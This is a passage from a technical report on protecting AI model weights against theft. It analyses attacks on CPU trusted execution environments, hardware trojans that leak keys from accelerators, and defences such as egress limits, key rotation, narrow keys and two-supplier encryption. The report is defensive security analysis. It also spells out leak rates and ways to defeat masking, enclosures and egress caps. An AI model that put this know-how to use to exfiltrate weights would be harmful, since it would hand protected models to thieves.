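All three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change that position, and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption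 in current CPUs, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The history of SGX supports this. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX for PCs, largely to protect films and other content from the machine's owner, who has physical access. Cloud companies then adopted it for servers, where the vendors assumed that the operator would guard the building.

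The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for an AI developer that runs its models in its own guarded buildings. But a developer that installs its weights on a customer's premises relies on the hardware to protect them from the customer, which the vendors don't promise.

By late 2026 the published changes were modest. Intel has proposed a "Platform Ownership Endorsement", in which the company operating a server signs a statement that it controls that CPU. If the operator resets the CPU's SGX identity, its identifier changes and old endorsements stop working, which lets the owner recover after a theft. According to the Ritual engineer, the scheme is optional and Intel hadn't yet released the tools for it. Intel also recommends a memory-integrity mode on its newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but this probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which can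 succeed just by reading memory traffic.

For the Gemini Lake chips, Intel changed its attestation service to point to an updated security advisory, a change it calls informational. In May 2026, AMD published a notice about the older Milan flaw that Shen and Qin had exploited.

NVIDIA published its reference architecture for running proprietary models on other companies' machines in March 2026, five months after TEE.fail. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the system to refuse a machine when the CPU or GPU evidence doesn't match the policy, and includes a procedure for disabling key release in an emergency. The evidence check wouldn't catch a good forgery, because the forgery contains exactly the evidence the policy expects. The emergency procedure helps once somebody has discovered the theft.

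In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid described verification on Blackwell as combining a TDX report with a separate GPU report. An owner who checks both still relies on the CPU's keys being secret. Some blockchain projects have begun to check a machine's location or accept only listed CPUs. A later section considers how an owner of model weights could apply such rules.

### Physical access and chip production

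The memory attacks required physical access to a running server, and the Milan attack required control of its host and firmware. A trojan requires access to a chip's design, manufacture or packaging, which is much harder to get. The success of a $1,000 attack is therefore no evidence that anyone could add a working circuit to an accelerator, connect it to the right key, or pick its signal out of the noise. The researchers also didn't need a covert channel, because they could read the data directly at the machine.

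These attacks did not extract a key from the accelerator. The B200's memory is inside the chip package, so an attacker can't place a board between the memory and the processor the way Chuang and colleagues did. Its keys may be harder to reach than a CPU's, but there has been little public testing of this.

A customer who wants to extract model weights from its own servers can currently do so for $1,000, without a hardware trojan. A trojan becomes worthwhile when the weights' owner guards the machines and accepts only CPUs on an approved list, or when chipmakers replace deterministic memory encryption.

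An attacker with access to chip production might find it simpler to steal keys from the manufacturer than to insert a trojan. The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every CPU they ship, because they need it to issue certificates, and that a government could compel them to hand it over. The engineer admits that this is speculation. If it is right, an insider could copy the key material without altering a chip, and inspecting the silicon would never reveal the theft.

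## Protecting keys inside the accelerator

The attacks on CPUs are a reason to give the storage key only to the accelerator. This can protect the key well against the machine's operator. But most of the protection consists of circuits on the accelerator, and a trojan would be on the same chip. The test for each measure is therefore whether it still works if part of the chip is malicious.

### How a chip stores a secret

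Manufacturers put the most permanent secrets in fuses, as NVIDIA does with the H100's identity key. A fused key survives power loss, and the chip can't replace it. That suits a root secret but not a storage key, which is loaded long after manufacture and differs from model to model.

The chip keeps storage keys and session keys in protected memory, which is ordinary on-chip memory behind circuits that block requests from other parts of the chip. These keys are erased when the chip loses power.

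A chip can also derive a secret from its own manufacturing variations, using a circuit called a physically unclonable function. When the power comes on, each cell in a small block of memory tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The pattern varies from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time on any one chip. Error correction fixes the few bits that flip, and a hash turns the result into a key. An attacker can't find the key in a chip that is switched off, and the manufacturer never needs to know it. But the secret is random, so the chip can only use it to prove its identity or to wrap a storage key that came from elsewhere.

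An isolated security processor usually protects these secrets. It has its own memory and firmware, and it can sign reports and derive keys for the rest of the chip without revealing the secrets it uses. The secure element that Thiergart and colleagues require in their SL5 draft would protect the keys used in attestation and encrypted data paths in the same way.

These choices matter a great deal against an attacker who opens the chip or takes over its software, but much less against a trojan. A trojan inside the security processor could read any of these secrets, because the processor has to read them too. A trojan elsewhere on the chip could copy a key that leaves the processor.

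### From storage to the encryption engine

A research design for Huawei's AI accelerators shows where a key travels. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, set out to protect models on an accelerator without relying on the CPU's confidential computing. They worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the same design, describe the path of the key in more detail:

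1. Huawei burns a root key into the accelerator's fuses during manufacture, and an on-chip security module guards it.
2. For each session, the module derives temporary keys from the root key and uses them in a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the model's owner. Both sides arrive at the same model key, and the module stores it.
3. The owner encrypts the weights with the model key and sends them to the host, which copies them into the accelerator's memory.
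4. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
5. General-purpose processor cores on the accelerator decrypt the weights in place, and the specialised AI cores start work.

In step 5 the model key has to leave the security module. The cores decrypt with their built-in AES instructions, so the key, or the round keys calculated from it, must be in their registers during decryption. A trojan in those cores could copy it there, whether the root key came from a fuse or from the chip's imperfections, and however well the module had guarded the model key beforehand. Dhar and colleagues used 128-bit AES, so a trojan sending one bit a second would leak the model key in about two minutes.

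The key has to travel mainly because decryption must be fast. Four of the accelerator's cores together decrypted up to 6.1 gigabytes a second, but only about 1.6 when they competed for shared cache memory. A small processor built for occasional signatures would probably be far slower. The problem is worse in commercial chips that encrypt their external memory. Mike Borza of Synopsys, a chip-design company, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that the encryption unit usually sits right beside the memory controllers, so that data passes through it on the way to and from memory. A chip with many memory controllers will therefore often need its memory key in many places.

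The Huawei prototype also runs on a single accelerator, and the largest model in its tests had 13 billion parameters. A leading model would need many accelerators with encrypted traffic between them. The prototype's links carry 480 gigabits a second, about ten times the most its cores can encrypt, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that encrypting this traffic would take dedicated hardware. A version for leading models would therefore put keys in more circuits, giving a trojan more places to reach them.

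If the temporary keys in step 2 depended only on the root key and values an eavesdropper could learn, anyone who stole the root key could decrypt old recordings. Adding a fresh secret random number to each derivation prevents this and preserves forward secrecy.

An accelerator could avoid handling the key only by computing on weights that stay encrypted. In a short talk, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) described homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, in which several machines jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read alone. She considered these methods resource-intensive but scalable, and gave no figures. With homomorphic encryption, a trojan in the accelerator could leak only encrypted data, so this approach fully passes the test. Ganji warned that an attacker monitoring a chip might still extract weights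 while it works on encrypted user data, but this seems to concern a chip that holds the weights unencrypted. Until such methods are fast enough for large models, some chip has to receive the key.

### The case for decrypting only in the accelerator

If the weights are decrypted only inside the accelerator, much less hardware and software has to be trusted. Dhar and colleagues point out that a CPU-based design relies on the CPU, the software that manages its protected areas and, if it uses a confidential virtual machine, that machine's whole operating system. They also cite side-channel attacks that had already undermined the CPU's protection. The memory attacks of 2025 strengthened their argument.

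The Huawei design treats the host's operating system, driver and AI software as potentially hostile. Cutting off the host's memory access stops it from reading decrypted weights, but the host could still try to make the accelerator copy them into its output. The design therefore checks the sequence of operations before it decrypts anything. The owner authenticates each piece of the model's program and the order in which the pieces run, and the accelerator aborts if the host has added, removed or rearranged any.

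Dhar and colleagues report a slowdown generally below 0.1% when running the Llama models they tested, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. Decryption also makes models slower to load. For a model with only 125 million parameters, it added 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71% of the normal loading time. The changes required about 2,000 lines of code and no new hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues want this arrangement for the most sensitive models, and also want the accelerator to encrypt its results before the host can access them. They note that current products fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment for memory isolation and code checks. They consider Ascend-CC a promising alternative.

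### What the accelerator gains is worth stealing

The same step puts a more valuable key in the accelerator. How valuable depends on what exactly the owner encrypts.

| Where decryption happens | What a trojan in the CPU could leak | What a trojan in the accelerator could leak |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, which re-encrypts the weights for the accelerator | The storage key, which opens any stolen copy | Session keys, which open a recording of the weights being loaded |
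| Accelerator, using the storage key | No key to the weights | The storage key, which opens any stolen copy |
| Accelerator, using a copy encrypted for one session | No key to the weights | The session's model key, which opens that copy |

NVIDIA's key-release flow follows the first row and the Huawei design follows the last. Encrypting a fresh copy for every session keeps the long-term storage key out of the accelerator, so this session's key couldn't open an encrypted backup stolen last year. However, an owner with a 3.6-terabyte model and thousands of accelerators has a strong incentive to encrypt the model once and send the same key to all of them, as in the middle row.

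A fresh copy also gives no protection against a dishonest operator. In the Huawei design, the host receives the whole encrypted model, so the operator can keep the file without tapping a cable or recording a transfer. The operator can then decrypt it once the trojan leaks the key.

A stolen root key would be worse still, because the thief could obtain the weights without first stealing an encrypted copy. Dhar and colleagues describe the fused key as an unforgeable identity, and Thiergart and colleagues also call identity keys in fuses unforgeable, but this holds only as long as the key stays in the chip. In NVIDIA's design, a thief who impersonates a GPU also needs a CPU that passes attestation. If the accelerator is the only trusted device, the owner checks no other identity, so a thief with the root key could imitate the accelerator on an ordinary computer, carry out the key exchange and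 receive the weights encrypted under a key the thief already has.

Decrypting on the CPU still leaves the owner exposed to trojans, because an attacker can then target either of two chips, usually made by different companies. Decrypting only in the accelerator leaves one chip to target, but a trojan there is easier to exploit.

The choice should therefore depend on who is likely to attack. For weights on a customer's premises, decrypting in the accelerator is better, because researchers have shown that a customer can cheaply defeat the CPU's protections, and nobody seems to have shown a key-leaking trojan in a data-centre accelerator. An owner that runs its own guarded buildings has less to fear from someone attaching a board to its memory. If it also expects a hostile state to tamper with chip production, it has a stronger reason to keep the storage key out of the accelerator and re-encrypt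 the weights on a separate, better-protected machine. The attacker would then need to copy the traffic inside the building as well as plant the trojan.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 and expect substantial changes. Several of the draft's requirements concern keys in the accelerator or tampering with the accelerator, but a chip with a trojan could satisfy most of them.

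| Requirement | Could a chip that leaks its keys satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A secure element that the host cannot read | Yes, because the trojan reads the key from inside the chip |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes, because the firmware is unchanged |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, possibly erasing it in response | Yes, if the trojan was there before the protection started working |
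| Tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance | Yes, because the tests cover memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware |
| Physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards | Perhaps, depending on how closely the inspectors look |
| Anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacture and integration | Not if the technology works, but the draft does not specify one |

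The requirement in the last row comes with the draft's warning that backdoors added during manufacture "bypass all other security mechanisms". Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask chip companies to protect the whole development process. They also tell buyers to negotiate security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

The NIST text beneath this requirement suggests obfuscation, or making a design deliberately hard to understand. This could help against an attacker at the factory, who has to find the key's location among billions of transistors. It does little against someone on the design team, and it makes the chip harder for inspectors to understand.

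The draft has a stricter rule against the same danger on links between buildings, where it requires two network encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's hardware doesn't expose the traffic. It has no equivalent rule for the chip that decrypts the weights. It recommends that buyers diversify their suppliers of critical components "where feasible", but this may not help much with accelerators, since few companies make them. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

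### Splitting the key into shares

In the simplest form of masking, the chip XORs the key with 256 random bits. The random bits and the XORed string are called shares. Either share alone looks random, but XORing the two restores the key. The encryption circuit processes the shares separately and combines only the outputs.

Splitting a key into two shares stops a trojan that can reach only one of them, such as one attached to a single part of the protected memory. It also defends against ordinary power measurements on a chip without a trojan. A trojan that reaches both shares has to send 512 bits instead of 256, which takes eight and a half minutes at one bit a second. The time grows in proportion to the number of shares, so even ten shares would take only 43 minutes. Frequently replacing the random bits helps somewhat, because shares from different moments don't fit together, but a trojan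 could copy all the shares at one moment and send them later. The trojan in the masked PRESENT chips defeated masking without collecting shares, by making the protected circuit itself leak.

Masking an encryption circuit that has to keep up with an accelerator's memory would also add substantial overhead. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus described to Semiconductor Engineering a plan to hide an AI model's calculations among random ones. "It takes time, it takes power, it reduces performance," he said of such methods. The overhead would be much greater for a model's calculations than for a key.

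Shares protect a key better if each one is on a chip from a different manufacturer, because a trojan in one chip can then leak only a random string. The chips must do their work without ever bringing the shares together, which is possible for signing or for unwrapping a key. However, they have to exchange messages for each operation, which would be impractical for the 225 billion blocks of a 3.6-terabyte model. An owner could protect an identity key or a root secret this way, but not the key that decrypts the weights at full speed.

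### Open and verified security processors

Most security processors are closed designs, so a buyer has to trust the manufacturer. An open design, such as OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, lets outsiders read the files that describe the circuit. Formal verification goes further by using software to prove that, for every possible input, the design files satisfy a stated property, such as "no signal outside this block depends on the key except through the encryption result".

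Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), consider openness essential for a different use. Their proposal would let AI developers prove to others, including rival governments, how they use their accelerators. It relies on an auditable "guarantee processor" that checks the accelerator's work, and on a secure enclosure around the hardware. No party would trust a processor that another had designed in secret, so Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source and want third parties to be able to verify that the device works as expected.

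An open, verified security processor would stop a trojan that a rogue engineer or a supplier added to the design files, if the trojan violated a property covered by the proof. It would also remove many firmware and logic flaws, like the one that exposed the root seed in AMD's Milan chips. It wouldn't stop a change made at the factory, because the proof applies to the design files, not the silicon. The proof also covers only the verified block, so if the security processor passes the key to an encryption engine elsewhere on a closed chip, a trojan in that engine can leak it.

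Publishing a chip's design makes a factory trojan easier to find, because a buyer's inspectors can compare the design files with their microscope images. For closed accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which the manufacturer builds the guarantee processor as a dedicated block within its chip and publishes only that block. An attacker at the factory could also use the published files to find where the keys are. The benefit to inspectors seems to outweigh this risk, since a state with people inside a chip company could probably obtain the files anyway, while outside inspectors could not.

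### Inspecting a sample

An owner could send some of its accelerators to a laboratory for destructive imaging. How many it needs depends on how widely the attacker spread the trojan. If a fraction f of the chips contains it and the laboratory examines n chips chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

When the trojan is in the design or in a mask, every chip contains it (f = 1), so imaging one chip is enough. If only 1% of the chips contain it, the owner must image 299 of them for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At 0.1%, the number rises to about 3,000. The laboratory must also recognise the change, which is harder on a leading accelerator than on the small chips in the published imaging test.

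Sampling therefore works best against trojans present in every chip, which would do the most damage. It is weak against an attacker who alters a few chips and directs them to one buyer. That buyer should at least test a random sample of its own deliveries, because a manufacturer's tests on its general stock would miss the altered chips.

The cheaper methods in the SL5 draft have narrower uses. Thiergart and colleagues mention X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical testing. X-rays could reveal an extra piece of silicon hidden in the package, so they address trojans added during packaging, but they would probably not show a few altered transistors among billions. Electrical tests have the limits described earlier, since measurements vary more between clean chips than they change when a small trojan is added.

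### Enclosures that erase keys

A secure enclosure surrounds a chip or a whole board and detects attempts to get inside. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show afterwards that someone opened them, from tamper-responding ones, which act at once, for example by permanently disabling the accelerator before the attacker can extract its keys. The SL5 draft similarly allows the hardware to erase sensitive data when it detects tampering.

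Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking an agreement, because it ensures that nobody could secretly alter a large number of devices. It is much less useful for protecting a storage key, because by the time an inspector finds the broken seal, the thief may already have decrypted a stolen copy of the weights, which can't be undone. Protecting weights therefore requires a response that stops the attack before it succeeds.

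Such an enclosure would stop someone from adding a malicious component after delivery or from attaching a probe or recording board, which is how researchers took keys from Intel's CPUs. It would not stop a trojan already in the chip when it was sealed, because using that trojan doesn't require opening the enclosure. The erasure might also fail, because the enclosure erases only the memory where the designers put the key, and a trojan could keep its own copy in a few hundred bits of storage the designers don't know about.

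The enclosure could still hinder a thief by keeping receiving equipment at a distance. If the board is sealed, the thief would have to measure the power supply from outside, after the filters and converters had weakened the signal. But power and network cables pass through the enclosure, and a key could leak through either.

Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with existing air and liquid cooling, fits standard data-centre racks and rarely gives a false alarm. If false alarms permanently disabled accelerators, even rare ones would be expensive across tens of thousands of devices. Erasing only the storage key would be much cheaper, because the owner could resend it after checking the machine.

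### A separate decryption chip

The other remaining option is to move the decryption key out of the accelerator and into a separate chip, which then has to do the decryption itself. Some GPU boards already carry a small security chip from another company. A separate chip that only stored the key would protect root and identity secrets from a trojan in the accelerator, but it would expose the storage key to the trojan by sending it to the accelerator each time the model was loaded.

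In Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design, the guarantee processor sits directly in the path of the data entering and leaving the accelerator, possibly in place of the network interface controller that connects it to other machines. This lets the processor check the accelerator's work without trusting the accelerator's internal operation. A decryption chip in the same place could receive the encrypted weights, decrypt them and pass them on. A trojan in the accelerator would then have access only to the weights, not the key, so the attacker would again have to smuggle out terabytes of data.

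The decryption chip could contain a trojan too, but it would be much easier to make trustworthy because it needs to do little besides AES, key exchange and attestation. A circuit that decrypts one 16-byte block per cycle at 300 MHz handles 4.8 gigabytes a second, so three of them would exceed the 10 gigabytes a second at which Asad and Grunseid loaded a B200. A chip made on an older manufacturing process could probably reach that speed, and the imaging team in the published test found every change on chips from processes older than 28 nanometres. The owner could also choose an open design and have the chip made in a different country from the accelerator.

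The weights would cross from one chip to the other unencrypted, and someone with physical access could tap them there. The owner would need to put both chips in an enclosure or encrypt the short connection between them with a session key. A trojan in the accelerator would then again have a key to leak, but that key would decrypt only traffic recorded on that connection.

A separate chip also has disadvantages against attackers who do not control the factory. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals within one chip are much harder to tamper with than signals between two. An attacker could also divert some accelerators before a separate guarantee processor is installed, which is harder if the processor is part of the accelerator's mask. These are good reasons to use a single chip if the accelerator's factory is honest, but an attacker who controls the factory would have access to both functions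 because they are built from the same mask.

The separate chip could be ready sooner than changes to the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and that older accelerators would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. An owner that buys new machines for its most sensitive models would have to wait only for the new designs. A part that fits existing accelerators avoids most of the delay, but it needs its own protection during manufacture and delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so work on changing the accelerators would have to start almost immediately.

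## Key management and egress limits outside the accelerator

A separate decryption chip would keep the storage key away from a trojan in the accelerator, but the owner can't be sure that chip is free of trojans either, so it makes sense to plan for a leaked key. A thief with a key still needs a copy of the weights encrypted with it. The owner decides where those copies are stored, how long each key stays in use and how much of the model it decrypts.

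### Capping the data that leaves

An egress limit is a hard cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Thiergart and colleagues rely heavily on one in their SL5 draft. They put every system that works directly with the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building, and want hardware to cap the traffic leaving it. The cap works even if nobody notices a theft. They don't give a figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They call for other controls where models are not much larger than the outputs the owner needs to send out.

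RAND's 2024 report proposed numerical egress limits. Its third security level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, its fourth to stop most state operations, and its fifth to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The table applies the limits to the 3.6-terabyte model assumed earlier.

| Limit suggested by RAND | Average rate | 256-bit key | Weights, compressed 32-fold | Encrypted copy |
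|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: 400 KB an hour for researchers running their own code on the weights | 890 bit/s | 0.3 seconds | 32 years | 1,000 years |
| Level 4: 5% of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware | 46 kbit/s | 6 milliseconds | 7.5 months | 20 years |
| Level 5: 50 GB a month in any form, including discs and paper | 152 kbit/s | 2 milliseconds | 10 weeks | 6 years |

(RAND equates the first limit to about 100 bits a second, which is probably a slip for bytes.)

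A key gets through every one of these limits almost instantly. RAND includes side channels in its list of attacks and notes that many people consider them too slow to leak a full set of weights, but that an attacker could use one to leak a key that decrypts the weights. Its output limits, however, are based only on the size of the weights.

A limit therefore protects against a leaked key only if it slows the theft of the encrypted weights. It does this well unless the thief can send the key back into the network, decrypt the weights there and compress them before taking them out. Compression cuts the time needed under the 5% limit from 20 years to 7.5 months. To allow for compression, RAND advised designers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. With that margin, the limit would fall to 0.5% a year, and stealing the compressed weights would take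 more than six years.

RAND allows an owner to have several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights, and the 5% limit seems to apply to each site separately. If so, a thief with access to 20 sites could take a different 5% of the encrypted file from each and have all of it within a year. An owner with many sites should set one limit for all of them.

The limit also applies only to connections that the owner knows about. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to have no outside connection. A single one-second connection at 256 bits a second would be enough to send a 256-bit key. Sending the encrypted copy of the weights at 10 Mbit/s would take all 300 connections, each lasting more than two and a half hours.

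Some of the experts RAND consulted considered output limits an extremely useful protection that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. How much a limit hinders work depends on what the owner does with the model. For a 3.6-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 950 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team but could be too little for a busy public service. For a company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own AI research, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave. The model could also send out only broad plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out.

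On effectiveness, the sceptics are right about any owner who caps the network but keeps encrypted backups outside it.

### Guarding encrypted copies like the originals

Anyone who worries about hardware trojans has to give up most of the convenience of storing encrypted weights almost anywhere. Encryption still protects the copies from ordinary thieves, but an attacker who has spent years getting a trojan into a chip will also try to get a copy.

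Thiergart and colleagues apply this reasoning to cables. Government rules for secure facilities require hardened conduits and alarms around cables that carry unencrypted secrets. Their draft extends the requirement to cables that carry any enclave traffic out of the secure area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. They leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

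Their rule for moving large files is less cautious. Enclaves at different sites may not connect over a network, so a transfer that exceeds the egress limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, "with appropriate physical safeguards". A courier can carry on one drive what would take 20 years to send under RAND's 5% limit. If a thief has a 0.1% chance of secretly copying the drive on each trip, an owner who moves a full copy once a month faces a 1.2% chance of theft over a year, and one who moves a full copy every day faces a 31% chance. Frequent trips are plausible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one model could be trained at several sites by exchanging each day's training updates on physical media.

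RAND is stricter at its fifth level. Media that carry ordinary data out of the isolated network should have a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the full weights, or 36 gigabytes for this model, so that a thief would need at least 100 of them. The weights may leave only inside a device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses keys without revealing them. The device could run or fine-tune the model but couldn't output its weights. An encrypted file that a leaked key could open would therefore never leave the network on its own. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

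A cheaper precaution is to encrypt each shipment with a single-use key. A dedicated machine at the receiving site decrypts the drive and then erases the key. No accelerator handles the key, so a trojan in an accelerator couldn't leak it to someone who intercepts the drive, though a trojan in the dedicated machine still could.

Owners also have to know where every copy of the weights is. RAND rates finding a less secure copy as one of the most feasible attacks. It cites Uber, whose user data attackers took from backups outside its main systems, and several companies that failed to destroy data on discarded drives. RAND recommends storing weights in a few centrally managed locations and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy. The same rules should cover encrypted copies, and owners should record which key decrypts each one.

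### Replacing keys before they leak

If a trojan leaks a key slowly enough, the owner can replace the key before all of it has leaked. This is called key rotation, and it requires encrypting the weights again under the new key. The speed of the leak depends largely on the building. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding, filtered power, shielded racks for the machines that process the weights, and a ban on wireless devices. In the earlier example, a signal a thousand times weaker than the noise could carry 1.4 bits a second. Shielding that weakened the signal by another factor of 10,000 would reduce the rate to about one bit every two hours, unless the receiver were inside the shield.

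At one bit an hour, a 256-bit key takes just under 11 days to leak. If the owner replaces it daily and the trojan always sends the key in current use, the attacker gets only 24 bits of each key. That leaves 2^232 possibilities, far too many to try. Weekly replacement would leave 88 bits unknown, which is uncomfortably few against a state with a lot of computing power. A sensible rule is to keep at least 128 bits secret, which means replacing the key before the trojan can send the other 128:

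| Rate of the leak | Longest safe life of a 256-bit key |
|---|---|
| 1 bit an hour | 5.3 days |
| 1 bit a minute | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 1 bit a second | 2 minutes 8 seconds |

A 128-bit key, like the one in the Huawei design, has no margin at all under this rule.

However, a trojan with 32 bytes of memory can defeat daily key replacement by copying one day's key and sending it out over the next 11 days. Rotation works better against trojans that make the encryption circuit itself leak, like those in the dopant and masking experiments, because they store nothing and reveal only the key in use.

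If the trojan does send Monday's key, the attacker also needs the file as it was encrypted on Monday. An attacker who copied the file that day can read it, because rotation doesn't change stolen copies.

Rotation is more useful with an egress limit. Under a cap of 10 Mbit/s, the encrypted copy takes 33 days to leave. If the owner re-encrypts it every day and the thief reads the current file as it goes out, the thief gets 33 pieces, each encrypted under a different key. Over those 33 days, a trojan sending one bit an hour leaks three of the keys, enough to decrypt about 9% of the model. The thief could avoid this by first copying the whole file to another machine inside the network, so the owner also has to watch for large internal copies. A trojan sending one bit a second would defeat both measures, since it could leak all 33 keys in under two and a half hours.

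#### Where the new keys come from

The chip could calculate each day's key from a root secret and the date, so the owner wouldn't have to send it new keys. But the trojan could then leak the root secret instead of the daily keys, which would take 11 days. With that secret, the attacker can calculate every key the chip has used or will use, much as someone with the stolen root seed of an AMD Milan chip can calculate its keys for every firmware version.

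If each day's key is calculated from the previous one and the old key is erased, someone who steals today's key can't recover yesterday's but can still calculate tomorrow's. To protect both past and future keys, a key server outside the chip has to generate each key at random and send it through a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange. If the server instead wraps the daily keys with a permanent key stored in the chip, that permanent key is still a root secret, and an attacker who steals it can unwrap every delivery they have recorded.

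Another shortcut is to replace only the key that wraps the storage key in envelope encryption. This takes almost no time because the weights are not re-encrypted, but a leaked storage key still decrypts the file.

Properly re-encrypting a 3.6-terabyte copy of the weights takes six minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but an owner with 100 copies would have to rewrite 360 terabytes a day. Replacing backups at other sites would also mean more couriers and more chances to intercept a drive. The machine that re-encrypts the weights handles the old and new keys and the unencrypted weights, which makes it a very attractive place for a trojan.

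### Narrow keys

Another approach is to limit what each key can decrypt. The owner gives each accelerator a fresh key that decrypts only that accelerator's share of the weights and works for only one session.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar principle in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of how to protect the research ideas behind AI models. These ideas are so compact that a spy can get them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study's main recommendation is to divide the information so that few people or machines hold all of it. A storage key is just as compact, but it is easier to protect because nobody needs to know it and the owner can replace it.

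The assumed model needs at least 45 H100s, so each one would hold about 2% of the weights. If every chip contained the trojan, the 45 keys would total 11,520 bits. The chips could all leak at once, so at one bit an hour per chip this would take only 11 days, but the attacker would need to pick up 45 separate signals. A receiver that could follow only one chip at a time would need about 480 days, and each trojan would have to store its key until the receiver got to it.

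It is uncertain how much a partial theft matters. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights is worth protecting, but warns that a portion such as 25% might provide dangerous capabilities. Many leading models consist of interchangeable sub-networks, and some of these may be useful without the rest. An attacker who wanted a quarter of the model would need the keys from 12 of the 45 chips.

Using each key for only a short time may be even more valuable. If a separate machine keeps the storage key and encrypts a fresh copy of the weights for each session, a thief with a leaked session key would have to record that copy as it is loaded and get the recording out of the building. Under RAND's 5% limit, getting it out would again take 20 years.

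RAND's fourth security level comes close to requiring narrow keys, perhaps unintentionally, because it calls for the weight-encryption key to be generated and kept inside the trusted execution environment. If each accelerator generates its own key, each needs its own encrypted copy of the weights, and a leaked key decrypts only that copy. RAND also requires the environment to run only audited, signed code that can't output the key, but this rule doesn't constrain a trojan, which is a circuit rather than code.

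Narrow keys mostly add encryption and copying work. When thousands of accelerators share a key, they can all load the same encrypted file, which nearby storage can cache. With narrow keys, the owner has to encrypt the weights separately for each accelerator. Filling 80 gigabytes of memory in each of 10,000 accelerators means encrypting 800 terabytes, which would take one machine 22 hours at 10 gigabytes a second, or a hundred such machines 13 minutes. All of these machines handle the storage key, so the owner has to trust them in exchange for relying less on the accelerators. This is worthwhile if the encryption machines are simple and come from a different supplier.

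### Two layers from two suppliers

The owner can also encrypt the weights twice, under two independent keys, and have two devices from different companies each remove one layer. A trojan in one device can then leak only one key, and a stolen file remains unreadable without the other.

The paired network encryptors that Thiergart and colleagues require between buildings follow the same principle, which the US National Security Agency calls the "Rule of Two". The reasoning applies equally to stored weights.

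The Crypto AG case is a good reason to use two suppliers. RAND recounts that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company, which made encryption devices, and weakened the encryption in its products. A customer who had added a second layer of encryption from an unconnected company would still have had some protection.

The benefit of the second encryption layer depends on how independent the two devices are. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a trojan that leaks its key. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. But if half of each device's risk comes from a shared chip factory where an attack would affect both, the chance is about 0.5%. The second layer then only halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different companies producing the encryptors, which would allow both to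 use chips from the same factory. An owner should ask where the chips are made as well as which company produces each device.

The layers also have to stay separate at both ends. If one machine applies both layers, or one key server releases both keys, a trojan there needs to leak only those 512 bits. After the first device removes the outer layer, someone who taps the connection between the devices needs only the inner key. Putting the two devices in one locked rack reduces that risk.

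Double encryption doesn't have to slow down loading, because the devices can work on successive parts of the file at the same time. To load an accelerator at 10 gigabytes a second, each layer would need about three of the AES circuits described earlier, which is a small amount of hardware. Operating the system is a heavier burden, because the owner has to buy, update and attest two sets of devices and run two key servers. The weights also become unreadable if either key is lost. If each key has a 0.1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the model is about 0.2%.

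### Rules for releasing keys

Every request for a key goes through the key server, where the owner can refuse it. Researchers have forged attestation reports using keys from deployed CPUs, so a valid report can't be the only condition for releasing a key.

A simple improvement is to accept only listed machines. Six servers with eight GPUs each would be enough for the assumed model. If each server has two CPUs, the list has 12 CPUs and 48 GPUs, instead of every genuine chip of those types. But a trojan in a listed chip could leak that chip's identity key, and the thief could then imitate a listed machine.

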